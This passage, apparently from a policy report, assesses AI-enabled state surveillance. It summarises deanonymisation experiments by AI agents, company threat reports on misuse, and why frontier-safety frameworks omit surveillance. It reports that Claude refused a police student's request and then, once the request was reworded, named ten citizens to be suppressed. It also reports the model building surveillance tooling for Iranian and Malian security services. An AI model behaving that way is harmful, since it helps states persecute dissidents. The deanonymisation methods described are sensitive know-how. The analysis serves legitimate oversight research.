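The argument depends on AI being able to identify the person behind an anonymous record and infer things about that person that aren't in any record. Several recent experiments have tested these abilities.

#### Movements

Thees and colleagues tested the case closest to Amodei's. They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of phone locations around each person's real home and workplace, imitating the patterns in a real broker's dataset. They gave the traces to AI agents, which are language models that can search the web and carry out many steps without supervision. The agents looked for each person's name using only public sources and were designed to stop when the evidence was weak.

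The agents named 19 of the 43 people and were right about 18. The researchers had searched the web themselves and judged that 25 of the 43 could be identified, so the agents correctly identified 72% of those. An attempt took 17 minutes on average and cost $2.24. Thees and colleagues cite a similar experiment from 2007, in which a researcher used home addresses and an online telephone directory to name about 5% of 172 drivers.

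Trying to identify the owners of all 12 million phones in the American dataset would cost about $27 million, at $2.24 each. The attempts would succeed less often than these figures suggest, because websites block mass searches and many countries lack Switzerland's detailed building register. The sample was also small, and the simulated traces may have been cleaner than real ones. But the agents often failed because the person lived in an apartment block or had little presence online. A government with a population register and the telephone companies' customer lists could identify many of these people without AI.

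Anyone who can link a name to a location trace can see everything else in it, including the person's visits to a doctor or a political meeting. Movements are less useful for guessing a person's general characteristics. *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026) tested whether people's movements reveal their social and demographic characteristics. Income was the easiest to infer, and the others could be inferred only weakly.

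#### Browsing

In 2006 the internet company AOL released its users' search histories without their names. For *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) removed histories in which people had searched for their own names or otherwise identified themselves. They then chose 40 in which the user repeatedly searched for the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. An AI agent with web access proposed names for these users, and the researchers confirmed ten of the names against public records.

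The agent's success rate of 10 out of 40 can't be generalised to ordinary users, because Ko and colleagues chose histories that were rich in clues. No one knows how many of the other 30 people could have been found two decades after their searches. But the agent combined clues that would not have identified anyone on their own, such as a specialised profession, local institutions and the venues a person went to. Once a history is linked to a name, so is every search in it about illness, debt or a family crisis.

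The advertisements a person is shown can reveal similar things. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) used more than 435,000 advertisements that Facebook had shown to 891 Australian volunteers. A language model inferred the volunteers' age, gender, education, employment status and party preference from the advertisements alone. It did better than guesses based on census data and at least as well as human judges, at 1/223 of the judges' cost and 52 times their speed. Meta had stopped letting advertisers target people by political belief in 2022, but the advertisements people saw still partly reflected their politics.

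#### Anonymous writing

Security services also want to know who is behind anonymous accounts. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI agent to identify each person from a summary of their posts. It correctly named 226, or 67%, and gave a wrong name for 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

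In a larger test, Lermen and colleagues matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When they adjusted the system so that 99% of its matches were correct, it found the accounts of 45.1% of the people. An older statistical method, adapted from a study of Netflix ratings, found 0.1%. The share the system found fell gradually as the number of candidates grew. With 90% of matches correct, it found 68.3% of people among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000. The researchers extended this trend to estimate that it would find 27% among 100 million candidates, a national scale.

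Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these people were probably easier to find than most, because someone who links an account to a professional profile isn't trying to hide. People who write more are also much easier to find. In another test, the system matched Reddit users across film forums by the films they discussed. It found 3.1% of those whose two sets of posts had one film in common, and 48.1% of those with ten or more. A careful dissident who posts rarely and gives away few details still has some protection, but someone who has written under the same pseudonym for years has much less.

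Posts can also reveal private characteristics of people whose identity is already known. *GraphProfiler* (2026) describes a system that infers attributes such as age, income and occupation from a person's posts. It succeeded 86.7% of the time on a synthetic set of posts covering eight attributes, and 84.6% on a second dataset. It cited supporting posts for more than 98% of its predictions, and removing those posts reduced its success much more than removing the same number at random. The system's stated purpose is to help people find and edit the few posts that expose them. A surveillance service could use the same feature to attach supporting quotations to each accusation, which might make officials more willing to trust a wrong accusation.

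#### Whole profiles

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether AI can assemble scattered facts into a picture of someone's life. The researchers gave an agent the names and affiliations of 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part, and had it search for whatever else was public. Using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model, the agent collected about 96 facts per person in 21 minutes, and 93% were correct. Human experts found about 15 facts per person searched in 18 minutes, all correct. The agent cost under $3 a person and could work on many people at once.

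Academics leave unusually full public records, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues chose them as a worst case. Even so, an error rate of 7% across 96 facts means six or seven false statements in each file. At $3 a person, compiling such files on all 100,980 people flagged in the earlier example would cost about $300,000. At the same error rate, the files would contain nearly 700,000 false statements, and an officer would have no easy way to identify them.

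These experiments support Amodei's argument about cost and automation more strongly than the claim that it works for "any person", because people with little online presence often weren't identified. None of the experiments combined real purchased records of one person's movements, browsing and associations, which is what Amodei describes. Combining them would probably make people easier to identify, because each kind of record can rule out candidates that the others do not.

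### What frontier models add

Security services had useful tools long before language models. Face recognition measures the features of a face and compares them with stored images, and a keyword filter finds messages that contain listed words. Both are cheap and fast. But with face recognition alone, officials can identify a person in a public square without learning why the person was there. A keyword filter will flag a history teacher who writes about revolutions and miss a protester who invites friends for "a walk on Sunday".

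Language models can interpret such messages in context and combine the results of several tools into one file. How much they improve on older methods depends on how structured the data is. Ko and colleagues repeated the Netflix experiment, trying to find a person's anonymous film ratings among those of 1,000 users from a few of that person's ratings with errors added. With eight ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right record 99.0% of the time, compared with 98.3% to 98.8% for the older method, depending on its settings. With only two ratings, GPT-5 was right 79.2% of the time, the older method 56.0% to 60.2%, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 53.3%. Lermen and colleagues found a much bigger improvement because they worked with free text, which the older method could use only after somebody had reduced it to a fixed list of attributes.

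Even with free text, only part of the work needs the strongest models. In their test with 89,000 accounts, Lermen and colleagues used a cheap search to narrow the field to 100 candidates, a fast model to pick the most likely one, and a stronger model to check that choice. Having the stronger model reason at length raised the share of accounts found from 36.0% to 45.1% when 99% of matches had to be correct, but made no real difference when 90% was enough. So a frontier model helps more when a service wants to avoid accusing the wrong person.

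Lermen and colleagues also argue that the models do not necessarily outperform people at this work. The models use clues a skilled investigator would recognise, but make them cheaper to follow up.

Cheap models are enough for most of the work. Chen, Tag and colleagues processed the Facebook advertisements with Gemini 2.0 Flash, partly because it was cheap. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are probably adequate too. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A government could run them on its own machines. Even if GPT-6 Luna cost OpenAI ten times its price to run, the computing needed to read the country's messages would cost only $20,000 a day.

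Thees and colleagues used a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they think open-weight models with 30 to 65 billion parameters could plausibly handle the more structured stages on ordinary hardware. Each attempt would then be cheaper, and no AI company would have a log of the searches.

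## Documented uses and their effects

Most public evidence of governments using general-purpose models for surveillance comes from the companies that host the models. OpenAI and Anthropic can see what users ask for, and both publish accounts of operations they have shut down. These accounts are detailed about what the AI did but contain little about what happened to the people under surveillance, because the companies rarely find out. The companies also can't see the use of models that security services run on their own machines. For older systems, by contrast, journalists and human rights investigators have documented arrests, but governments keep most of the software secret.

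### Pitches, proposals and code

In February 2025 OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes operators typing prompts by hand, in Chinese, during mainland business hours. They used ChatGPT to look up politicians and think tanks and translate screenshots that included announcements of Uyghur rights protests in Western cities. They also used it to write sales pitches and debug code for a tool they called the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to the pitches, the tool collected posts from platforms such as X, Facebook and Telegram, searched them for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China, and passed the results to the Chinese authorities. The operators had ChatGPT proofread claims that the results had reached embassies and intelligence agents monitoring protests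 in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom.

OpenAI could not verify those claims or find out whether anyone had deployed the tool, and it saw no sign of the tool running on OpenAI models. The code most often specified Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. ChatGPT helped with the engineering and marketing, but this much weaker model was apparently meant to do the monitoring.

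Several later cases involved even less direct help. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user who wanted project plans for a social media "probe" that would scan six platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. Another user, probably connected to a government entity, wanted a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". It would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by people classed as high-risk, a category the user did not define. Both users asked for documents, not a working system, and OpenAI could not confirm that any government agency had used either tool. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), published in June, describes a request to design a system that would scrape posts by "key persons", analyse their videos and send risk alerts. ChatGPT produced about 500 words of general advice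 on storing and managing data, but none on collecting it.

Refusing to help does not necessarily stop an operation. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the same user asked it about two weeks later to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

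In other status reports, the user described a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, more than 100 tactics, and locally run models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI found online activity that matched several of these claims. For example, the user described provoking a dissident named Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filing thousands of complaints about his replies. X had restricted Hui's account, although OpenAI could not confirm why. The campaign against Takaichi reached almost nobody. The most popular meme OpenAI found on Pixiv, an art-sharing site, had 108 views.

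### Engineering a surveillance platform

Anthropic has published cases in which a general-purpose model did much more. The most serious, described in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), comes from Mali. A single Claude subscriber, probably a consultant working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to do most of the engineering for Lakana 360, a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks.

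Lakana 360 collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a speaker who changes SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, infer secret meetings, and match individuals against the national biometric registry. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records. The consultant had the warrant requirement removed from the component that writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number.

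A language model on the intelligence service's own machines, not Claude, writes those dossiers, so when Anthropic banned the consultant's account, it cut off the engineering help but left the platform running. Anthropic does not name anyone the service detained because of Lakana 360, but it notes that the US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists.

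Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two Iranian units that it associates, with high confidence, with paramilitary and domestic security agencies. Both units fed information into a case-management system called Arman, in which a person's file contains their national ID number, beliefs, criminal record, social media accounts and a tab marked "action". One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It used Claude to build a web interface for Arman and to analyse 155,216 tweets, from which it picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit, based in Qom, used Claude to build a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times utility, that harvested people's identities from social networks.

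Claude refused the units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but it fulfilled many of their requests for surveillance software. Such software requests are harder to recognise as surveillance because a developer can ask for a search page or a database connection without saying what the database contains.

### Replacing analysts

In the Chinese cases that Anthropic found, Claude did the daily work of intelligence staff. One operator ran four streams of dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong members, each with a section on leverage the state could exploit. Anthropic writes that the unit once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. Another operation processed 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day, scored them for political sensitivity and turned them into government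 briefings. Anthropic considered this operation notable for its place in the bureaucracy "rather than displaying any novel capabilities".

A third operator, who knew no Arabic, was trying to recruit informants close to Uyghur military units in Syria. Claude turned messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups into profiles of people who might be vulnerable because of money problems or separation from their families. It then drafted approaches in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. It declined several requests, including one for help with covert interrogation.

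The closest case to automated repression involved a police academy student in China. Claude at first refused to produce a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest. When the student reworded the request, Claude produced guidance naming ten private citizens who should be stopped from petitioning, summoned for coercive questioning or closely monitored. Nobody outside the Chinese police knows whether officers acted on it.

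Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) reviewed these cases in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, written for the Citizen Lab, which researches digital threats to civil society. According to *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of their article, they concluded that AI can replace some of the linguists, trained analysts and software engineers that digital repression used to require. They also noted that Anthropic had not shown that any of the surveillance led to a physical attack, and that one company's findings over a few months cover only what that company could detect. Some of the attributions are also weak. For example, Anthropic has only low confidence that the operator in the Syrian case was a contractor for Chinese state security.

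### National systems built on older AI

The best-documented harm comes from systems that governments built without language models. In Xinjiang, China, police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to combine biometric, medical, utility, location and communications data, mainly about Uyghurs. Sania and colleagues report that the platform is connected to cameras with "Uyghur detection" algorithms, and that officials can add entries about religious behaviour, such as donating to a mosque.

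The platform's computer vision is advanced, but investigators found that basic rules, not machine-learning predictions, determined whom the authorities detained. This simple step did the most damage. Such a rule might flag everyone who meets a listed condition, which a spreadsheet can do. The scale of detention in Xinjiang depended on how broad the data was and how willing officials were to act on it.

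Moscow introduced its face-recognition system, Sfera, as a convenient way to pay for the metro. By 2022, according to reports that Sania and colleagues cite, the authorities had used it to detain 141 residents for protesting. Past protesters also described being arrested shortly before major holidays, before any protest had begun.

Much less is known about Oculus, a Russian system that automatically scans online material. Hussain and Vincent, drawing on earlier research, write that the state uses it to suppress content and to monitor people who share restricted material. They also report that Iranian agencies have used software to estimate public opinion from the sentiment of texts. Both uses are close to what a language model now does, but neither account includes the number of people the authorities punished as a result.

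### Democracies

Sania and colleagues found that democracies also have features that enable authoritarian practices. In the United States, cameras from the company Flock Safety read licence plates in more than 6,000 cities. Police must log a reason for each search, but investigations found that many reasons were too vague to audit. Informal sharing arrangements also let federal agencies get around state laws that restrict access to the data.

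US immigration enforcement uses both older AI and language models. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has run face-recognition searches on driver's licence databases to identify undocumented immigrants, as Hussain and Vincent note. People had provided those photographs to get a licence. More recently, the Department of Homeland Security's inventory of its AI uses in 2025 listed a tool from the software company Palantir that uses commercial language models to translate and summarise tips from the public for ICE investigators. Translation and summarisation are ordinary capabilities of language models. The inventory does not show how many arrests followed from the tool's use or how often its summaries were wrong.

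Democratic oversight sometimes works. Amsterdam tested a system called SlimmeCheck for detecting welfare fraud and found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch citizens. After several bias audits, the city scrapped it. Unlike in Xinjiang or Moscow, outsiders could examine the system and officials were willing to drop it.

### Effects on protest and speech

*AI-tocracy* by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) is the strongest attempt to measure whether surveillance reduces opposition across a whole country, which a list of cases can't show. The paper examines face recognition in China, matching 9,267 reports of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly three million government purchases from 2013 to 2019. When an area experienced unrest, its local government bought significantly more face-recognition technology in the following quarter.

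It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Governments buy more surveillance where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make the technology appear to cause protest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used differences in weather, which affect how likely people are to gather outdoors and which local governments can't control. In areas that had already invested heavily in face recognition, weather that favoured protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere.

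This is good evidence that the technology helped suppress protest, though not a direct measurement. Areas that invested heavily may have differed in other ways, such as having more police. The unrest data also come from news reports, so tighter censorship could look like fewer protests.

The study provides little evidence about language models, because its data end before security services could have used them widely. Face recognition identifies people who have come to a protest, whereas a language model that reads messages might find the organisers beforehand. That could make the language model more effective than face recognition, or less effective if organisers stop writing things down. But the study suggests that a government can weaken opposition with a commercially available technology that would cross no threshold in today's frameworks.

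*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined self-censorship by tracking visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects over 32 months. Readership dropped after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance became public, and the longer-term trend also changed. Total visits are not enough to determine why any one reader stayed away, and avoiding an encyclopedia article is a much smaller sacrifice than leaving politics.

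The drop followed news about surveillance, not a change in the surveillance itself. A government that uses a language model to read messages in complete secrecy may therefore not discourage anyone until it starts making arrests. No study has yet measured how much knowing about language-model surveillance changes what people say or whether they protest.

Interviews provide more detail about how monitoring affects individuals. *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* recounts earlier Citizen Lab research in which exiled dissidents and members of diaspora communities described fear and isolation, and some censored themselves or gave up activism. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Silenced by Surveillance* describes how Carine Kanimba's phone was infected with Pegasus spyware while she was seeking the release of her father, a Rwandan dissident. She called it "horrifying" that the people spying on her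 could know where she was and what she thought. These accounts come from people who were targeted and agreed to talk, so they cannot show how common the effects are. Pegasus also relies on hacking, unlike software that sorts messages a government already holds.

### Why incident counts mislead

Public databases of AI incidents are particularly unreliable for measuring the harm from state surveillance. People the police question seldom learn that software selected them. Officials have strong reasons to keep the system secret, and journalists often need a leak to discover it.

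Company threat reports have further gaps. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, and OpenAI calls its findings "a limited snapshot" that reflects individual users rather than large-scale adoption by institutions. The companies report on customers who break their rules, so a government agency that uses a model as its contract allows would not appear, however many people it monitored. According to the same Chinese-language summary, Pundyk and colleagues think OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI may be encountering operations similar to the ones Anthropic found, but without standardised reporting nobody can compare the companies.

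OpenAI's February 2025 report on Peer Review described one surveillance tool, and Anthropic's September 2026 report described about ten surveillance cases. The increase could mean that misuse is growing, or that companies are investigating more or publishing more of what they find.

The counts are an even poorer measure of severity. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, records Peer Review as a single incident based on press reports. By the same method Lakana 360 would be one incident, although it covers about 25 million SIM cards and Peer Review involved a tool that may never have operated. The counts also depend on how an incident is defined. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which draws on public incident statistics, defines an incident as an event in which AI directly or indirectly causes consequences such as injury, property loss or infringement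 of rights. A secret file on a dissident might infringe that person's rights for years before anyone could record it. The same assessment leaves out military uses.

### How much depended on frontier models

Sania and colleagues conclude that AI-enabled authoritarianism does not "depend on highly capable models". The six systems they examined support this, but they chose systems with enough public documentation to study and did most of their research in the summer of 2025, so newer or better-hidden systems could differ. The cases from the threat reports show in more detail what a frontier developer could have controlled.

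| Case | What did the monitoring | What a frontier developer could have withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Merged databases, cameras and simple rules | Nothing |
| Moscow's Sfera | Face recognition | Nothing |
| Peer Review | Apparently Llama 3.1 8B, run locally | Help with code and sales pitches |
| Mali's Lakana 360 | Interception software and a local language model | Most of the engineering |
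| Iran's Arman | A state database and the units' own tools | Some of the tools and analysis |
| Chinese religious affairs desk | Claude | The analysis, until the office switched models |

The harms with the strongest evidence are in the first two rows, and no frontier developer could have prevented them. In the other cases, withholding a frontier model would have affected the operators, but investigators have not confirmed what happened to the people the operators watched.

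The operators in Anthropic's surveillance cases also used less powerful models, all from the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines rather than the Fable or Mythos classes. They mostly needed ordinary coding, translation, summarising and classification. Some of the Iranian operators also built malware, which a framework's cyber safeguards might hinder, but the Chinese desks needed no malware. Anthropic ended the operators' access under its usage policy, not its Responsible Scaling Policy.

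Lakana 360 is the strongest evidence that better models matter. One consultant did work that would otherwise have required a team of engineers, and a weaker coding model would probably have made the project slower or more expensive. Anthropic might have delayed the project if it had recognised its purpose early enough, but could no longer do so once the platform was running on local hardware.

On the public evidence, a framework that covered surveillance could have prevented only a small part of the harm documented so far. It could have prevented the most harm where a model helped build a surveillance system or did the analysis itself, and both uses appear mainly in cases from 2026. It is uncertain whether the preventable part is growing, because the security services best able to run their own models are also the least likely to appear in threat reports.

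## Why the frameworks' tests tend to leave surveillance out

OpenAI's five criteria for choosing Tracked Categories largely explain why surveillance is missing from its Preparedness Framework. This section applies them to the earlier example of a security service that uses AI to read the messages of 10 million people and flags about 101,000 of them as suspects. OpenAI does not appear to have assessed a system like this, so the verdicts below are based on the wording of the criteria.

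| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Verdict on monitoring 10 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path to severe harm, enabled by frontier AI | Passes on the path; doubtful on the need for frontier AI |
| Measurable | Capability tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Probably fails |
| Severe | A plausible scenario that ends in severe harm | Passes only if thousands die or suffer grave injury, or the economic damage is enormous |
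| Net new | An outcome nobody could achieve at that scale, by that actor or for that cost with existing tools and without frontier AI | Depends on the state and on the baseline year |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the severe harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it after the outcome occurs | Fails on speed; disputed on irreversibility |

A risk has to meet all five, so one clear failure is enough to keep surveillance off the list.

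### Plausible and measurable

The steps from monitoring to harm are easy to describe, and authorities in Xinjiang and Moscow have already taken many of them using older software. OpenAI does not require such a precedent, since it accepts that a new risk may need safeguards before it has hurt anyone.

The words "enabled by frontier AI" are a bigger obstacle. Small, cheap models can sort messages, and the developers of the Peer Review tool apparently chose one. OpenAI could reasonably conclude that this harm doesn't depend on its most advanced models. That conclusion would be harder to defend for building a whole surveillance platform, as in Mali, or for agents that investigate thousands of people individually.

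Assessing one model at a time can also hide the danger. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, examined the first version of Anthropic's policy and argued that several models, each below the threshold for catastrophic risk, might exceed it together. A surveillance service, for example, can use one model to transcribe, another to translate and a third to classify, and an evaluator who tested each separately would find nothing alarming. Kasirzadeh suggests that developers could simulate how models interact, but doubts that the simulations would predict real events well enough to be the only safeguard.

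The system probably fails on measurability. Evaluators can easily score a model's translations, but a hospital and a secret police force want the same skill, so the score does not track the potential for harm. This failure alone would not stop OpenAI from making surveillance a Research Category, its label for abilities that need more study. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi argues that putting a risk in this category is still too lenient, because a risk does not shrink when nobody can quantify it, and that OpenAI should track such risks anyway, using cautious qualitative judgement until it has better tests. Thezvi makes this argument about the Research Categories in general, but it applies equally well to surveillance.

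### What counts as severe

To meet OpenAI's definition, a scenario must kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI does not say whether imprisonment itself could count as a grave injury.

Suppose the state detains everyone on its list. If 2% of them die in custody, about 2,000 people are dead and the scenario is severe. If the state instead holds them for five years and releases them all uninjured, only the economic loss counts. At $10,000 of lost income per person per year, the loss is:

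- 100,980 people × $10,000 × 5 years = about $5 billion

That is a fortieth of $200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" could reasonably mean. To reach $200 billion through lost income alone, the state would have to imprison four million people, or 40% of the population. Measuring harm in dollars makes the same repression count for less in a poor country. If people earned ten times as much, imprisoning 400,000 of them would be enough.

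Fear is even harder to count. If it stops the other 9.9 million people from criticising the government, nobody has died and the economy may look much the same.

Kasirzadeh criticises numerical definitions like this one because the companies give no rigorous justification for the numbers. A developer that wanted to avoid stricter rules could argue for a higher death-toll threshold. Kasirzadeh wants international working groups, including ethicists and economists, to set the thresholds and consider how to include harms such as disruption to society.

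Anthropic began with similar numbers. Its 2023 policy, which Kasirzadeh quotes, defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Kasirzadeh objected that this leaves out indirect causes. That matters for surveillance because the model produces a list and police officers make the arrests.

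Anthropic's current definition no longer includes the figures or the causal test, and it gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. Harms that can't be counted can now qualify, but only if they are vast.

| Harm | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprisonment of 100,000 people | Only through deaths, grave injuries or economic loss | Probably the same, and only if the model was the direct cause | Probably not, in one country |
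| A population afraid to speak | No | Probably not | Only if it destabilised global systems |
| Permanent loss of political freedom | No | Probably not | Arguably, if it lasted and spread |

So OpenAI's definition is more likely than Anthropic's current one to cover a bloody crackdown in one country, and less likely to cover a lasting dictatorship in which few people die. Mass surveillance most often frightens many people and leads to the imprisonment of some, and neither definition clearly covers that.

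A framework could define harm differently. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that have to comply with the EU's code of practice, has the developer review risks to fundamental rights and to society as well as to health and security. The August 2025 draft gave freedom of expression and the concentration of power as examples, but METR cut these examples from the passage in November. All the harms in the table would at least qualify for review under the template. METR does not present the template as its view of an ideal framework.

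### New for whom

The "net new" criterion is easier for surveillance to meet than it first appears, because OpenAI counts an outcome as new if its scale or cost is new, or if the actor could not achieve it before.

A poor state with 10 million people and an annual output of $1,000 per person, or $10 billion in total, would need about 174,000 people to read every message by hand. At $10 a day each, they would cost $635 million a year. That is over 6% of the country's output, a larger share than most countries spend on defence. A cheap language model could do it for about $1.3 million a year. Surveillance on this scale would be new both in its cost and to this state, which could not have afforded it before.

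A rich state might already have built mass monitoring by 2021, with its own engineers, statistical classifiers and large police databases. The model may save it money and detect irony more often, but the people the state watches are in much the same position as before, so the outcome is hardly new. The two states might use the same model with the same instructions, yet applying OpenAI's criterion would lead to a different result for each.

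The answer also depends on the date of the baseline. OpenAI's wording refers to what people can "currently" achieve with existing tools, but gives the tools available in 2021 as an example. If assessors keep the baseline at 2021, cheap software that understands the meaning of messages in dozens of languages is a large change. If they move it forward each year, today's open-weight models become existing tools, and the poor state gains nothing new from OpenAI. With a moving baseline, assessors can stop considering a dangerous practice because it has become common.

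thezvi noticed how much the choice of year matters in another category. OpenAI measures AI self-improvement against its researchers' productivity in 2024. With a 2021 baseline, thezvi argued in 2025, its models would already have been very close to the High threshold.

Companies use similar reasoning when they decide how strong their safeguards must be. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Google DeepMind reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk.

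Nearly every developer could truthfully say that it adds little to the risk from surveillance, because customers can go to another developer, but the total risk might still be large. Anthropic partly addresses this problem by promising to acknowledge in its regular risk reports when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is relatively small. If it applied the same rule to surveillance, it would have to describe the whole danger and not only its share.

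### Can surveillance become irreversible?

OpenAI's last criterion was meant for events like the release of a pathogen, after which people can do little to prevent the deaths that follow. Surveillance systems usually grow over years, and somebody could, in principle, turn one off between the first linked database and the first mass arrest. The arrests may take one night, so an assessor who treated them as the outcome might consider the harm instantaneous. But the monitoring system on its own is clearly not instantaneous, so it has to be irremediable to meet the criterion.

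#### The case for entrenchment

People normally correct a government's abuses by noticing them, telling others and finding enough allies to win an election, a court case or a confrontation in the street. A security service that reads everyone's messages can find the organisers while they still have few allies. Each failed attempt gives the service more data on who sympathised and discourages everyone else from speaking out.

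A government that replaces most of its watchers with software also needs the loyalty of far fewer people. It still needs police and soldiers, but it can use the same software to read their messages.

Kasirzadeh argues more generally that harms can accumulate. Automation in many areas of life could add up to a catastrophe even if no single system is catastrophic, and AI-driven misinformation could gradually destroy trust in democratic institutions. Population monitoring can build up in the same way. A tax database, a transport card and a phone register are each defensible, but together they can eventually form a monitoring system without any official deciding to build one.

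thezvi offers a useful argument about persuasion that carries over to surveillance. The post grants that if people can deal with a harm after it starts, this is a good reason to leave it out of a framework. Persuasion may not be that kind of harm, because an AI that can persuade people can persuade them not to stop it. Surveillance could block its own correction more crudely, by identifying whoever tries to end it so that the police can arrest them.

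#### The reply

Regimes with excellent surveillance have fallen. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, ran one of the densest networks of informers in history, and the government it protected collapsed within months in 1989. Surveillance does not repair a failing economy, win a war or settle a succession dispute.

Laws also change. In 2015, two years after Edward Snowden's disclosures, the US Congress ended the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. A government can stop a surveillance programme halfway, unlike an epidemic, by cutting off access to the data, deleting the files and releasing the prisoners.

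This is a strong answer to the claim that AI surveillance would make a regime permanent, which no evidence yet supports, but a weaker answer to the more modest claim that surveillance can keep a bad government in power for many more years. The Stasi relied on tens of thousands of staff and many more informers, so its fall is a poor guide to how long a system that needs few people would last. The evidence from China that face recognition reduces protest also suggests that the technology delays the correction of bad government, though not that it prevents it. Some of the harm done during that delay, such as years spent in prison, cannot be reversed.

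OpenAI does not specify how long a harm must last to be irremediable, or who must be able to remedy it. Officials in Amsterdam could scrap a biased welfare system because the law and the press still worked. In a dictatorship, the only people who can end surveillance may be those who ordered it. The same system could therefore reasonably be considered remediable in one country and close to irremediable in another.

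OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement because a rapid acceleration in capabilities is "potentially irremediable" and might have severely harmful consequences that are hard to predict. It does so even though faster research kills nobody directly and nobody has shown that its effects would be impossible to reverse. If OpenAI were as willing to consider indirect and uncertain harm from surveillance, an entrenched police state could plausibly meet its criteria for both severity and irreversibility. The remaining difference is that reading messages, unlike self-improvement, doesn't depend on frontier abilities.

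### Persuasion as a precedent

OpenAI has already had to decide whether its framework should cover a political risk. The framework's first version, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside weapons and cyberattack. According to the text thezvi quotes, a model would have reached the Critical level for persuasion if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief "that goes against their natural interest".

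In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion and did not make it a Research Category either. It said that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Its examples of its own contribution were its support for state bills on tracing the origin of AI-generated content and its work with C2PA, a coalition that develops technical standards for this.

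A company could say the same about surveillance, which depends on courts, privacy law and the conduct of police, but a danger can need both a public response and a company's own safeguards. OpenAI does not treat the need for public health measures as a reason to stop testing its models. For its most dangerous level of biological ability, it promises both to contribute to pandemic preparedness and to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

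Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that experts disagreed about the decision. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at the Brookings Institution and elsewhere, said it ignored context, because persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. But an anonymous safety researcher thought it reasonable to rely on OpenAI's terms of service, and said that persuasion is difficult to test before release and more amorphous than an attack with a biological weapon.

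Radsch's objection applies even more strongly to surveillance than to manipulation. Although some people are easier to persuade than others, a sufficiently manipulative model would be dangerous almost anywhere, whereas a model that sorts messages is dangerous only when certain people or organizations use it.

#### The return of manipulation

Thirteen months later, a similar risk reappeared in OpenAI's second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four "systemic risks", the EU's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. OpenAI may not have changed its mind, since it wrote this document to meet legal requirements, and the EU code on which METR based its template treats manipulation as one of the main risks to assess.

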